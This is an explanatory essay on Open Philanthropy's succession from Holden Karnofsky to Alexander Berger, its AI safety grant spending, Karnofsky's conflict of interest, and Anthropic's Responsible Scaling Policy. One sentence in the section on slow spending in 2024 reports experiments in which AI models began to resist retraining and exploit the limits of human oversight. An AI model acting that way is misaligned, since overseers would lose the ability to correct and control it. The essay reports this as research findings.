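# The change of leadership at Open Philanthropy: Holden Karnofsky, Alexander Berger and the AI program

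## Two chief executives with separate portfolios, 2021 to 2022

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is an American organization that advises very rich donors on how to give their money away. It is one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes, and it also spends heavily on global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder, ran it from its independence in 2017 and shared the post of chief executive with fellow co-founder Alexander Berger from June 2021. Karnofsky gave up the post in July 2023 to work on AI full-time and left the organization in April 2024. Berger has been sole chief executive since July 2023. Karnofsky had overseen the AI grants while Berger worked on health, science and animal welfare, so the handover left people who cared about AI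 risk wondering what would happen to the AI program.

### From GiveWell Labs to an independent organization

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld launched GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with strong evidence behind them and recommend them to donors of any size. *Announcing GiveWell Labs* (Karnofsky, 2011) described two limits of this method. GiveWell's researchers chose their fields in advance and turned away charities outside them. They also could not tell a charity how much money a recommendation would bring, so they needed charities that could use almost any sum. GiveWell Labs dropped both constraints. Its researchers could consider any giving opportunity in any sector, and donors committed $1 million before anyone had picked a project. The researchers spent about a quarter of their time on it.

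In the same year, GiveWell's staff met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a married couple whose fortune came largely from Facebook, which Moskovitz had co-founded. They had set up a foundation, Good Ventures, and Karnofsky (2012) reported in *GiveWell and Good Ventures* that they meant to give away most of their wealth. In the Stanford PACS interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna recalled that most people had advised them to follow their passions, but that this advice had not helped them much and they partnered with GiveWell instead. Good Ventures now has no staff of its own.

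The partnership became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Karnofsky (2014) wrote in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the project was then only a brand, and that its staff formally belonged to GiveWell or Good Ventures. It became a separate company on June 1, 2017. One reason, Karnofsky (2017) wrote in *The Open Philanthropy Project Is Now an Independent Organization*, was that the project did much more debatable work than GiveWell, and he did not want to risk GiveWell's reputation for thoroughness. The founders chose a limited liability company over a private foundation, giving up a tax deduction on running costs so that staff could also recommend investments and, in principle, political contributions. The first board members were Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld, Karnofsky and Berger.

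The company employs the staff but does not make the grants. Staff study a cause, investigate a possible recipient and write a recommendation. The money usually comes from Good Ventures or from a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor directs gifts to charities. Open Philanthropy stated on its website that Tuna and Moskovitz funded most of its grants and covered its operating costs. Other donors have since become more important. Coefficient Giving (2025) reported more than $4 billion in grants since its founding, including over $100 million in 2024 from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz.

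Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that Open Philanthropy is "not a foundation" and does not ultimately control what Tuna and Moskovitz do with their own money. In the earliest days, the whole approval process was an email to Tuna. Later the couple left more to the staff, though how closely they followed the work varied from year to year. A chief executive can decide whom to hire, which causes to study and which grants go forward for approval, but cannot set the size of the budget alone. Tuna and Moskovitz remained the funders when the chief executive changed, so any account of the effects of that change has to consider their influence.

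### Karnofsky and Berger

Most of Open Philanthropy's ways of thinking came from Karnofsky. Berger (2024), in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*, credited him with "hits-based giving", accepting many failed grants in exchange for a few very large successes, and "worldview diversification", dividing the money among several moral outlooks rather than staking it all on the one that seems strongest. He also credited Karnofsky with changing first his own mind and then the organization's about how much weight to put on global catastrophes. Open Philanthropy began making grants on AI risk in 2015, when hardly any other philanthropists were interested. By 2021 Karnofsky was also writing a blog, Cold Takes, where he argued in a series of posts that this could be the most important century in human history, largely because of AI.

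As a Stanford student, Berger took time off in India, where he walked past begging children every day on his way to the school where he worked. In 2010 he searched the web for the best charity and found GiveWell. He told this story in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing*, a July 2021 podcast interview. He volunteered for GiveWell for part of a summer, adding footnotes to its website, and joined in July 2011 as its fifth employee, according to EA Forum's *Alexander Berger*. That year he also donated a kidney to a stranger. He helped found GiveWell Labs, led the early selection of causes, above all in US policy, and later managed the work on science, land use and farm animals.

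### The division of June 2021

In June 2021 Open Philanthropy promoted Berger to co-CEO. In *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky wrote that the promotion recognized an existing division of responsibilities. Berger had for some time led most of the work aimed at verifiable results within a lifetime, by Karnofsky's account, while Karnofsky had moved towards causes aimed at the very long-run future. After the promotion, both men reported directly to the board.

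Karnofsky kept the grants on AI risk and biosecurity. He also kept the effort to increase the number of people working to safeguard the long-run future, including members of the effective altruism community, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. His portfolio also included "worldview investigations", research into the major assumptions behind the choice of causes, such as how dangerous powerful AI is likely to be. Berger took global health and development, scientific research, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, and a team that looked for new causes.

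Karnofsky's half was called "Longtermism" until 2023, when it became Global Catastrophic Risks (GCR). Staff had been calling Berger's half "near-termism", and before that "short-termism", which Berger thought was even worse. They settled on Global Health and Wellbeing (GHW), partly because the old name suggested that the people working on it didn't value future generations. Karnofsky instead described three differences between the portfolios.

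The first difference was in how the teams used evidence. Berger's team gave more weight to precedent and track record, while the longtermist team often worked on problems that had little of either. Karnofsky stressed that this was a difference of degree, since Berger's team also funded scientific research and policy advocacy that would probably fail but might do enormous good.

The two portfolios also produce results at different speeds. Karnofsky expected GHW grants to have a recognizable effect within about ten years, whereas some premises of the longtermist work might stay unsettled for decades. Berger told 80,000 Hours that when campaigns to get hens out of cages started winning, funders could see it, and the money going into them grew more than tenfold. If nobody could have observed the first victories, he said, nobody would have known to expand. He acknowledged that longtermists get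 some feedback too, for instance on whether they are making intellectual progress or managing to hire.

The third difference was the unit used to value grants. GHW staff asked how much a grant added to health, measured for example in years of life, or to wellbeing. Longtermist staff asked how much it raised the probability of a very long-lasting, positive future. GHW staff could do arithmetic with their unit. They assumed that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the recipient's income, so $1 to someone living on $500 a year counts for as much as $100 to someone on $50,000. By 2024 Berger could state the cost-effectiveness bar, the minimum good per dollar expected of a grant, as a single number. Each dollar had to do as much good as giving $2,000 to a person earning $50,000 a year, or roughly one extra year of healthy life for every $50 spent.

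No comparable calculation exists for a grant to an AI research group. Comparing a slightly lower chance of catastrophe with years of healthy life requires a view on how much future generations count and how far to trust an argument with little evidence behind it. Having two chief executives therefore made sense, because each could apply his own measure consistently and leave Tuna and Moskovitz to decide how much money each side should get.

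In practice, each man could change his own list of causes. Karnofsky and Berger reported in their joint review of the first year, *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, that on Berger's side the criminal justice program had become an independent organization, Just Impact, with $50 million in seed funding, and new programs had opened on South Asian air quality and foreign aid policy. On Karnofsky's side, researchers published long reports on AI, including Tom Davidson's on whether AI could make the world economy grow far faster and Joseph Carlsmith's draft on the existential risk from power-seeking AI systems. The division was not strict, and in 2022 Davidson also contributed a study of the social returns to productivity growth to GHW's research on choosing causes.

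Berger's portfolio, Global Health and Wellbeing, accounted for more than half of the organization's employees and giving when he became co-CEO. Berger (2023) reported in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that roughly 70% of all funding through 2022 had gone to this portfolio and 30% to the longtermist one. Open Philanthropy's total funding grew from about $400 million in 2021 to more than $650 million in 2022. Of this, it allocated $300 million for 2021 and $350 million for 2022 to GiveWell's recommended charities.

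Berger explained that longtermist spending had been limited mainly by the number and size of good opportunities, so the 70/30 split was not a ranking of the two causes. In 2021 he had told 80,000 Hours that the longtermist team was "significantly underspending its budget because they don't know where to put the money". That limit was already loosening. By Berger's later count, longtermist grants grew more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the number of staff making them only doubled. Open Philanthropy's available assets then fell by almost half during 2022, which made the trade-off between funding the two portfolios much clearer.

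### A succession planned since 2018

Karnofsky's June 2021 announcement contained no hint that he might leave. In February 2023, however, Karnofsky (2023) wrote in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he, Berger, Tuna and Moskovitz had been "actively discussing the path to Open Philanthropy running without me since 2018", one year after the organization became independent. He called Berger's promotion a major step on that path. He wrote that at both organizations he had co-founded, he had aimed from the first day to build something that could be great without him and then move on. He cited GiveWell, which Hassenfeld now led, as an example of this going well.

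This account dates from Karnofsky's departure, and a departing executive has reasons to describe his exit as long planned. But two things support it. Moskovitz, replying under the same post, called the succession one of the few decisions that the four of them had always made together. Berger had also had a trial run as sole chief executive during Karnofsky's parental leave in 2021.

ChatGPT's release and FTX's collapse, both in November 2022, cannot explain why Open Philanthropy prepared Berger to take over. The talks began more than four years before those events, and his promotion came well over a year before them. The two events may still have affected when Karnofsky left and what he left for.

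While Berger was co-CEO, the writer Applied Divinity asked him, in *Alexander Berger On Philanthrophic Opportunities And Normal Awesome Altruism*, to imagine waking up in Karnofsky's body with the longtermist portfolio to run. "Things would not be that different, honestly," Berger answered. He said he would continue the work on AI safety, biosecurity and community growth. At the margin, he would lean towards grants that make sense from several moral outlooks and away from those that look good only to someone with particular contrarian views.

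A co-CEO is unlikely to criticize his colleague's half of the organization in public, so Berger's answer is somewhat weak evidence of what he thought. He was less diplomatic in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he said that longtermist recommendations tended to become either rather bland or hard to defend as reliably good, and that work on health and incomes appealed to him far more, "because we know how to do that". The two interviews suggest that he wanted the AI work to continue but would not have chosen it for himself.

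### The Wytham Abbey grant

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, an old manor house near Oxford, tested the arrangement more than any other. In December 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to the Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity that housed several effective altruism projects, to buy, renovate and run the house as a venue for conferences and workshops. The grants totaled £17,324,697, or about $23.2 million, according to Good Ventures' grant record, *Effective Ventures Foundation*. They belonged to Karnofsky's portfolio, as part of the effort to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks.

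The case for buying an event venue near Oxford had some merit. Events had drawn many people into the field, and rented venues in the area were expensive and booked up early. The charity could also sell the building later, so the staff estimated the true cost at a few million. Money seemed plentiful too. The FTX Future Fund, a new funder backed by cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, was making huge commitments in the same field, and Open Philanthropy had lowered its own standard for grants in response. But when the purchase became public, critics saw it as a movement devoted to frugal, effective charity buying itself a castle.

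Berger later listed the grant among his own mistakes. He regretted not speaking up as co-CEO. He had judged that the purchase posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy as an institution, "so it wasn't my place to try to stop it", and had missed the harm to the reputations of many people and organizations that had nothing to do with the building. He did not consider it a mistake that the venue fell below the higher bar Open Philanthropy adopted after FTX collapsed. He argued that a funder whose grants all still look good after its expected funding has halved was spending too cautiously before.

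That reasoning follows from the division of labor. Karnofsky's staff could act quickly on a proposal that met their own standard, without first persuading people who measured benefits in years of healthy life, and for most grants this was a clear gain. But damage to reputation could spread between portfolios. The headlines could hurt a malaria charity with ties to effective altruism as much as an AI research group. The chief executive who oversaw the malaria grants felt he had no standing to object, and only the board had authority over both men.

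It is much less certain that a single chief executive would have refused the grant. Berger wrote his account more than two years later, when he knew the outcome, and he also warned that organizations can become unable to make decisions if they worry too much about appearances. An objection from him would not have been a veto. As sole chief executive, he had Open Philanthropy ask Effective Ventures to sell the house, which sold in November 2025 for £6 million, less than the charity had paid.

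## Karnofsky steps down and leaves, 2023 to 2025

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in stages over fourteen months. On February 23, 2023, he announced a leave of absence to try working on AI safety himself. The leave was to start on March 8 and last around three months, possibly longer. Berger ran the organization alone during the leave and became its sole chief executive on July 27, 2023, when Karnofsky took the title of Director of AI Strategy. On April 29, 2024, Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, the AI company where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and a co-founder.

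### Why he took leave

Karnofsky gave two reasons in February 2023. He worried that transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, could arrive within the decade. He called this "too likely for my comfort", though he did not put the chance above 50%. He thought he might help more by working on the problem directly than by choosing grants. He also preferred building organizations to running one indefinitely.

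A reader asked whether Karnofsky was switching from a marathon to a sprint because his timelines (his estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive) had become shorter. He answered that timelines were part of the reason, along with the opportunities he saw and the stage Open Philanthropy had reached. He didn't expect to work longer hours, and was working less than he had a few years earlier, "basically because I'm a dad now".

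The succession talks went back to 2018, and Karnofsky and the other leaders had been preparing this step for over a year. Still, AI progress probably made the change feel more urgent. Moskovitz wrote under the announcement that "as AI heats up" he was excited and "frankly somewhat relieved" that Karnofsky was making the change.

### Safety standards for AI companies

Karnofsky wanted to start with safety standards, promises that AI companies would make before they had a dangerous model. A company would first list the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice build a biological weapon, and then test its new models for early signs of them. It would also say in advance which protections such a model needs, such as filters that block requests about weapons and security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. If a model showed one of these abilities before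 the protections were ready, the company would pause until they were.

He later called these promises "if-then commitments". They let a company prepare for severe risks without slowing down over dangers that may never appear. But they work only if tests can detect the danger in time and companies keep their word. Karnofsky hoped that companies would adopt the standards voluntarily at first and that governments might enforce them later.

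During 2023 Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic wrote its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments of this kind, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large AI developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks.

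### Whether he could do more as a funder

Some readers thought he was making a mistake. A commenter called Cinera was "surprised and confused", and expected Karnofsky to contribute much more to AI safety as chief executive of Open Philanthropy than through direct work. He had spent years learning to choose grants and was in charge of one of the field's largest sources of money. Far more people could write research papers than could do that job.

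Moskovitz agreed that Karnofsky had a lot of leverage as a funder, but replied that people with that much knowledge of the subject were in "shockingly short supply" and that Karnofsky could now apply his more directly. Another commenter, catherio, thought the word "direct" was misleading, because getting companies to agree on standards is a form of leadership and Karnofsky was good at that. Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy but was speaking for herself, could even see a case for him studying machine learning and finishing some research projects to prepare for building a team later.

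The objection is weaker than it looks, because the money did not leave with Karnofsky and other staff could still recommend grants. The loss was the difference between his judgment and his successors', which may have been large but was much smaller than the whole value of the AI program. He had also spent a good part of the previous year or two writing his blog, so he was not giving grantmaking his full attention.

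The standards spread quickly in their first year. METR and the companies' own staff deserve much of the credit, and nobody can say how much slower it would have gone without Karnofsky. But he had unusual access because he had sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and was married to Anthropic's president. These ties probably made AI companies willing to listen to him, and they also gave other people a reason to distrust him.

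### From Director of AI Strategy to Carnegie

When Karnofsky announced his leave, he expected to join or start another organization if he went into AI safety full-time. By July he had changed his mind. In *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy*, which announced Berger's appointment on behalf of the board, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was the best place for him to work on AI safety, "at least for the time being". Emily Oehlsen, who had joined in 2021, took over Berger's old portfolio.

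The arrangement lasted nine months. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) wrote that he was no longer much involved in grantmaking, but that people could easily think he was because he had overseen it for years. He called this confusion a significant problem. People who hope for a grant tend to be careful around anyone who might influence it, and he wanted to get away from the "power dynamics" of philanthropy. He also thought Open Philanthropy would benefit from less ambiguity about his role in its decisions, especially given his marriage.

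Carnegie appealed to him because it was well outside his usual network, and he wanted to reach people who knew about international affairs and took AI seriously as a security problem but were outside the community already focused on AI risk. As a visiting scholar at its California office, he continued the work on standards. His main paper there was *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer on the framework. In December 2024, he proposed six possible future AI abilities that could deserve advance commitments in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024). Six days later, he argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products* (2024) that companies should treat risk management as they treat their products, releasing early versions and then improving them.

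### The conflict of interest

Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, Anthropic's chief executive, were among the OpenAI employees who left in late 2020 to found Anthropic. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* that Karnofsky and Dario had once been roommates. Through his wife, Karnofsky had a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic while he oversaw grants meant to reduce the risks of AI.

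The day after he announced his leave, a commenter named Ofer asked how he would handle this. Ofer pointed out that Amodei had become a vice president at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined its board, and that Open Philanthropy, under Karnofsky's leadership, had decided in 2017 to generally stop publishing disclosures of such relationships. He also worried that the safety standards could easily become self-regulation that mostly served to look helpful and keep governments away, and that a person with a stake in the AI companies might go along with it through bias and self-deception.

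Karnofsky replied a month later. He wrote that he regularly disclosed his marriage, often at the start of a meeting if he wasn't sure the other person knew. His wife had pledged to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, though the pledge was not legally binding. She had not pledged any of her OpenAI equity. He said he might limit himself to giving advice without formal powers, or decide that he couldn't work on standards at all. He noted that much of the advice on standards would come from employees of AI companies, whose conflict was more direct than his, and that nobody could reasonably exclude them.

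Adam Scholl raised the matter again when Karnofsky moved to Carnegie. Scholl wrote that the conflict seemed more alarming if Karnofsky was going to influence national policy. He guessed that Karnofsky might be among the ten people in the world who would lose the most money if governments paused AI development, and asked whether the couple would sell the equity.

Karnofsky answered that his wife had no plan to sell all of her Anthropic equity, and that the decision was hers. He said the shares had important voting rights, so giving them up could affect who controlled the company. He argued that selling would not make him impartial either, since he would still be married to Anthropic's president. He added that his new position gave him no authority over grants, and that readers could judge his arguments on their merits. He had said publicly that the world would pause AI development if it were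 up to him, and he believed that nearly everything he advocated would, if anything, lower the equity's value.

He was right that selling the shares would not have made him neutral, but it would have made his financial interest much smaller, and the size of that interest matters. Disclosure gives listeners reason to be careful, but it does little about the self-deception that worried Ofer.

Some groups that seek money for AI safety work also test or criticize AI companies. While Karnofsky worked at Open Philanthropy, those groups could reasonably wonder whether annoying Anthropic might hurt their chances of a grant. His departure removed most of that worry, but not all, because he said he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board "at least for the time being".

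Karnofsky has since left the board. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* lists Tuna, Moskovitz, Hassenfeld and Berger as the company's managers. He is the only one of the five original members to have left. He is not on the board of the affiliated research nonprofit either. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, published before the organization was renamed in November 2025, already listed him on neither board, so he must have left between April 2024 and the renaming.

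### Anthropic

Anthropic did not announce that it had hired Karnofsky. The news came out in February 2025, after he updated his LinkedIn profile. A spokesperson told Mathews and Goldman that he was a "member of the technical staff" working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on safety planning for highly advanced AI, and that he reported to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder. Karnofsky (2026) wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he started spending a lot of time advising Anthropic on the policy about a year after the company adopted it, so he began this work while still at Carnegie.

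He explained the move in July 2025 to Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast. He argued that a company at the frontier can invent cheap safety measures that its rivals will copy, and can study the most powerful models and tell the world what it finds. Critics object that Anthropic speeds up the race by taking part in it. Karnofsky replied that too many of the other companies don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic slowed down, and would hire the people it lost. He still wanted the whole world to slow down, but he did not think one company could make that happen by stopping alone.

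Karnofsky drew on his years as a funder. He called the cage-free egg campaigns probably the most successful program Open Philanthropy had had. Many companies had given in after fairly small protests, whereas changing the law was far harder. He hoped AI companies would also accept safety measures that placed little burden on them, and he was comfortable aiming to improve the situation even if it would still not be good.

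Karnofsky's largest piece of work at Anthropic has been version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on February 24, 2026. He started pushing for it in February 2025 and led its development. Many people had understood the earlier policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop unilaterally if it could not make its models safe enough. The new version drops that implied promise. It separates the measures Anthropic plans to take whatever its rivals do from those it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

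People generally understood the old commitments to require protection against government-backed hackers at the higher levels of danger. Karnofsky had come to think this was impossible within about two years without pausing AI development, potentially for years. The tests were also less clear than he had hoped. In May 2025 Anthropic turned on stricter protections because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. Nine months later, after a randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expected a company that paused on such evidence to look alarmist and persuade nobody.

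He does credit the old policy with one partial success, getting many teams at Anthropic to work together on filters against weapons-related requests. He believes the company would not have made the filters as strong without the policy.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had promised to pause, but he maintains that a pause by one company was never a core goal of such policies. In its first post on them, METR did allow a careful company to continue if reckless rivals raced ahead, provided the company said openly that its work was no longer safe.

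Joining Anthropic made Karnofsky's position easier to understand, since nobody can now mistake him for an independent expert, but it also sharpened his conflict of interest. He could only make arguments at Carnegie, whereas he now helps write the rules for a company in which his family owns a large stake, and he reports to one of its founders. In 2024 he had said that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of that stake. Version 3.0 of the company's policy is hard to reconcile with that statement. By his own account, declaring that a model had reached the higher danger levels "could be extremely damaging to the company" under the old policy, because the company would then have had to slow down or pause. Removing that requirement removed a risk to the shareholders. His reasons may still be right, and the research institute RAND had independently judged the highest level of security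 to be out of reach for now. But this is the kind of decision Ofer was worried about in 2023, and outsiders cannot check how much the money influenced it.

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued Daniela Amodei's holding at about $14.2 billion, based on the price investors had paid that spring. The $14.2 billion includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky, worth at most about $16 million at that price. If her pledge of 80% covers the whole holding, the couple would keep about $2.8 billion.

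The argument about voting rights may also be getting weaker. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no economic value. If the offering proceeds on those terms, Amodei could probably sell many of her ordinary shares without much effect on who controls Anthropic.

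## The AI program under Berger, 2023 to 2026

Two days after Karnofsky announced his leave in February 2023, a commenter named Jack Malde asked whether Open Philanthropy might now spend less on longtermist causes such as AI risk. As Malde understood it, Berger put global health first, so a "non-longtermist" would lead the organization.

Moskovitz replied the same day that this oversimplified Berger's views and that he expected an "increase, not decrease". He thought Open Philanthropy was spending too little on existential risks, even setting aside the far future. The FTX Future Fund was gone, his own timelines had shortened over the previous five years or so, and Open Philanthropy had not used its full theoretical budget in 2022.

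The increase Moskovitz had predicted took two years to come. Grants to reduce catastrophic risks hardly grew in 2023. Grants for technical AI safety (research on how to make AI models behave safely) came to only $46 million in 2024, then more than tripled to $157 million in 2025.

### The case for spending more on catastrophic risks

At the end of 2022, while Karnofsky was still co-CEO, Open Philanthropy began reviewing how Tuna and Moskovitz should divide their money between GHW and GCR. Berger reported the outcome in March 2024. Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its GCR spending over the next few years, if staff could find good enough grants. It would cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, less than a third of what it had allocated to them for 2022.

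FTX was a large part of the argument. Open Philanthropy had predicted that the Future Fund would eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, a forecast that Berger called very wrong in hindsight. When the fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy cut its estimate of total future giving in the field by more than half. Its own dollars became more valuable, because good projects that the Future Fund would have paid for now needed another donor.

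To estimate how much more valuable an extra dollar would be, staff assumed logarithmic returns, their default when they have no clear data. Under this assumption, a field that receives S dollars in total does k × ln(S) of good, where k is a constant, and the next dollar adds k/S. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion therefore does as much good as going from $20 billion to $40 billion. If a field expected $20 billion but will get only $10 billion, the next dollar does twice as much good as it would have.

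The arithmetic is correct, but the inputs are uncertain. The logarithm is a rule of thumb that assumes funders choose the best projects first. The estimate of the lost money came from the same forecast that had just failed. If Open Philanthropy had never expected the tens of billions, it would have changed its plans much less when FTX collapsed, but it would also have had reason to spend more on AI beforehand.

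Open Philanthropy's losses also favored GCR. In March 2024 its available assets were still about 25% below their level at the end of 2021. A funder with less money should raise its cost-effectiveness bar, and Open Philanthropy roughly doubled the bar for GHW grants. A higher bar rules out the most grants when a portfolio's grants are all about equally cost-effective. Suppose the bar is 10 units of good per dollar. Five health grants offer 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 units, and five grants on catastrophic risks offer 12, 30, 60, 100 and 300. Doubling the bar to 20 eliminates all five health grants but only one of the others.

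Berger believed that the real portfolios looked something like this, with health grants clustered near the bar and GCR grants spread widely above and below it. But he had better evidence for the health grants. Some of the spread in GCR may come from errors in the estimates, and staff may have overrated some of the grants that look superb.

The sudden public interest in AI was harder to weigh. AI risk was no longer neglected as a topic, but Berger saw few other philanthropists paying for work on it. Governments were passing laws, holding summits and founding AI safety institutes, so policy grants were more likely to achieve something. He also thought the problem had become more important, because rapid progress had led him to expect AI to change the world more.

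Open Philanthropy promised to double GCR spending while keeping the higher bar it had set for GCR grants after FTX's collapse, because Berger wanted to avoid the "rashness and profligacy" of the FTX years. Staff estimated that the pool of grants above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year, fast enough to double in under two years, though there were early signs of a slowdown. If the growth stopped, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money to other causes, and it had not decided which.

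Tuna and Moskovitz were also becoming more involved. Berger wrote that he was working with them more closely than before, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's input. Tuna in particular wanted a larger role. In 2024 Good Ventures left a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and stopped expanding into new causes by default. Berger thus took over as staff were losing some of the freedom they had a few years earlier. This probably did not harm the AI program, since Moskovitz already thought it needed more money.

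### Who ran the AI grants

Berger handed GHW to Oehlsen at once but took much longer to find someone for Karnofsky's half. In the autumn of 2023 he hired Howie Lempel, who had led the organization's first work on catastrophic risks in 2014 and had since run two of its major grantees, 80,000 Hours and Effective Ventures UK. Berger learned that Lempel was thinking about a new job only because Luke Muehlhauser, who led the grants on AI governance, told him.

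In early 2024, Berger announced in *Introducing Open Philanthropy's New Leadership Team* that Lempel was now interim managing director for GCR. Berger hoped to make the appointment permanent, but both men wanted a trial first. In mid-2024, Oehlsen took over the biosecurity program, which had been part of Lempel's portfolio. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) announced that Oehlsen was now President and would oversee the AI work as well. Lempel was no longer on the leadership team, and Berger gave no reason. The whole team except Berger and Oehlsen had changed within a year, and for part of 2024 the organization had several interim leaders at once.

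Oehlsen had worked on policy and research at DeepMind before she joined Open Philanthropy, but she had been promoted through the health side. From March 2025, the two most senior people responsible for the AI program had both come from GHW, which Malde had worried about. AI safety spending more than tripled that year.

The managers below them changed too. Ajeya Cotra had run the technical safety research grants but decided in 2024 to focus on tracking AI progress and planning for short timelines. Open Philanthropy looked outside the organization for a senior person with long experience in technical safety but failed to find one. Peter Favaloro took over the grants in late 2024 and built a team to manage them.

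Claire Zabel stepped down in early 2024 after more than five years leading the team that brings people into work on catastrophic risks. She didn't know what she would do next, and Berger hoped she would stay. She stayed and now leads a team called Short Timelines Special Projects. Its job is to find and start projects that would matter most if transformative AI is only a few years away. Besides making grants, the team can recruit founders, do its own research and invest in companies.

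Muehlhauser was the main source of continuity. He kept the whole AI governance portfolio, which covers laws, company policies and international agreements on AI, until the summer of 2026. On July 9, Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney would take over U.S. AI policy. Watney had co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes scientific and industrial progress, which Open Philanthropy supported early on. Muehlhauser had helped recruit Watney to take over this work, and renamed his own team "AI Governance & International Policy". He may still make some U.S. grants until Watney's team can handle all of them.

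There is little sign that Muehlhauser was pushed aside, although employers tend to describe such changes kindly. Watney now oversees both U.S. AI policy and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which tries to speed up economic growth. Under Karnofsky, AI policy belonged to a separate portfolio with its own way of measuring success.

### The slow spending of 2024

In March 2025 Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy should have expanded its technical AI safety work earlier and was "now playing catchup". By his first count, it had committed roughly $50 million to this work in 2024, about half of it for better tests of what AI agents can do. He also thought it had been slow to hire anyone for AI information security, which includes preventing the theft of a company's models. Staff had long known that this was important, but in recent years nobody had clearly been in charge of it.

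One of the two reasons Berger gave for the slow spending on technical research was the difficulty of hiring qualified senior people. The problem predated his time as sole chief executive. GCR grants had grown so much faster than the program staff that by 2022 the average employee was responsible for over three times as much money as in 2019. Berger had already conceded in 2024 that the GCR side hired too slowly, and he blamed his own "under-investment" for nearly failing to hire Lempel.

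He also said that the results of earlier technical grants had been disappointing, and that staff were too slow to see how AI progress was changing this. For years, safety researchers had predicted that advanced AI systems might resist retraining or exploit the limits of human oversight. By 2024, models were starting to do this in experiments, so researchers could study the behavior directly and test remedies. This meant that a program that had returned little in 2020 could now be a very good use of money.

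The staff shortage Berger inherited does not excuse this second mistake, because he had been in sole charge for all of 2024. One might also expect this kind of mistake from a chief executive who doubted that AI would keep improving so fast. But Karnofsky's staff had made the earlier disappointing grants, and Cotra, who ran the technical program for most of 2024, took short timelines seriously. A chief executive who expected faster progress might therefore not have made the missing grants either.

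The politics of AI also became less favorable that year. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required AI developers to assess risks before releasing a model, and a well-organized lobby against safety regulation appeared. Berger had not predicted such strong opposition, and he wondered whether safety advocates had provoked some of it by overreaching. Technical research, by contrast, was becoming more productive.

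Early in 2025 Favaloro's team published a call for research proposals with at least $40 million to spend. It also changed the approval process to move faster. By the end of the year, technical safety spending had reached $157 million across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Muehlhauser's team gave over $140 million to AI governance in the same year, according to Coefficient Giving's 2026 job advertisement *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*.

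In the same advertisement, Coefficient Giving expected to make around $1 billion in GCR grants in 2026. It gave only slightly more than that to all causes in 2025. The forecast includes biosecurity and efforts to bring people into the field, so comparing it with the roughly $300 million for technical safety and governance in 2025 would exaggerate the growth. Berger warned in March 2026 that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Some teams would spend their time helping to create new organizations, which would take far more work per dollar at first, but those organizations could absorb much larger sums in 2027 and 2028.

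Coefficient Giving is still limited more by staff than by money. Each GCR grantmaker is already responsible for more than $10 million a year on average, and in spring 2026 the organization told potential applicants that it had more promising opportunities than its staff could evaluate. Some people it wants to hire could earn millions of dollars a year working on safety at an AI company. Berger has considered raising salaries, though he doesn't expect to match the companies' pay.

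### How Berger changed his mind about AI

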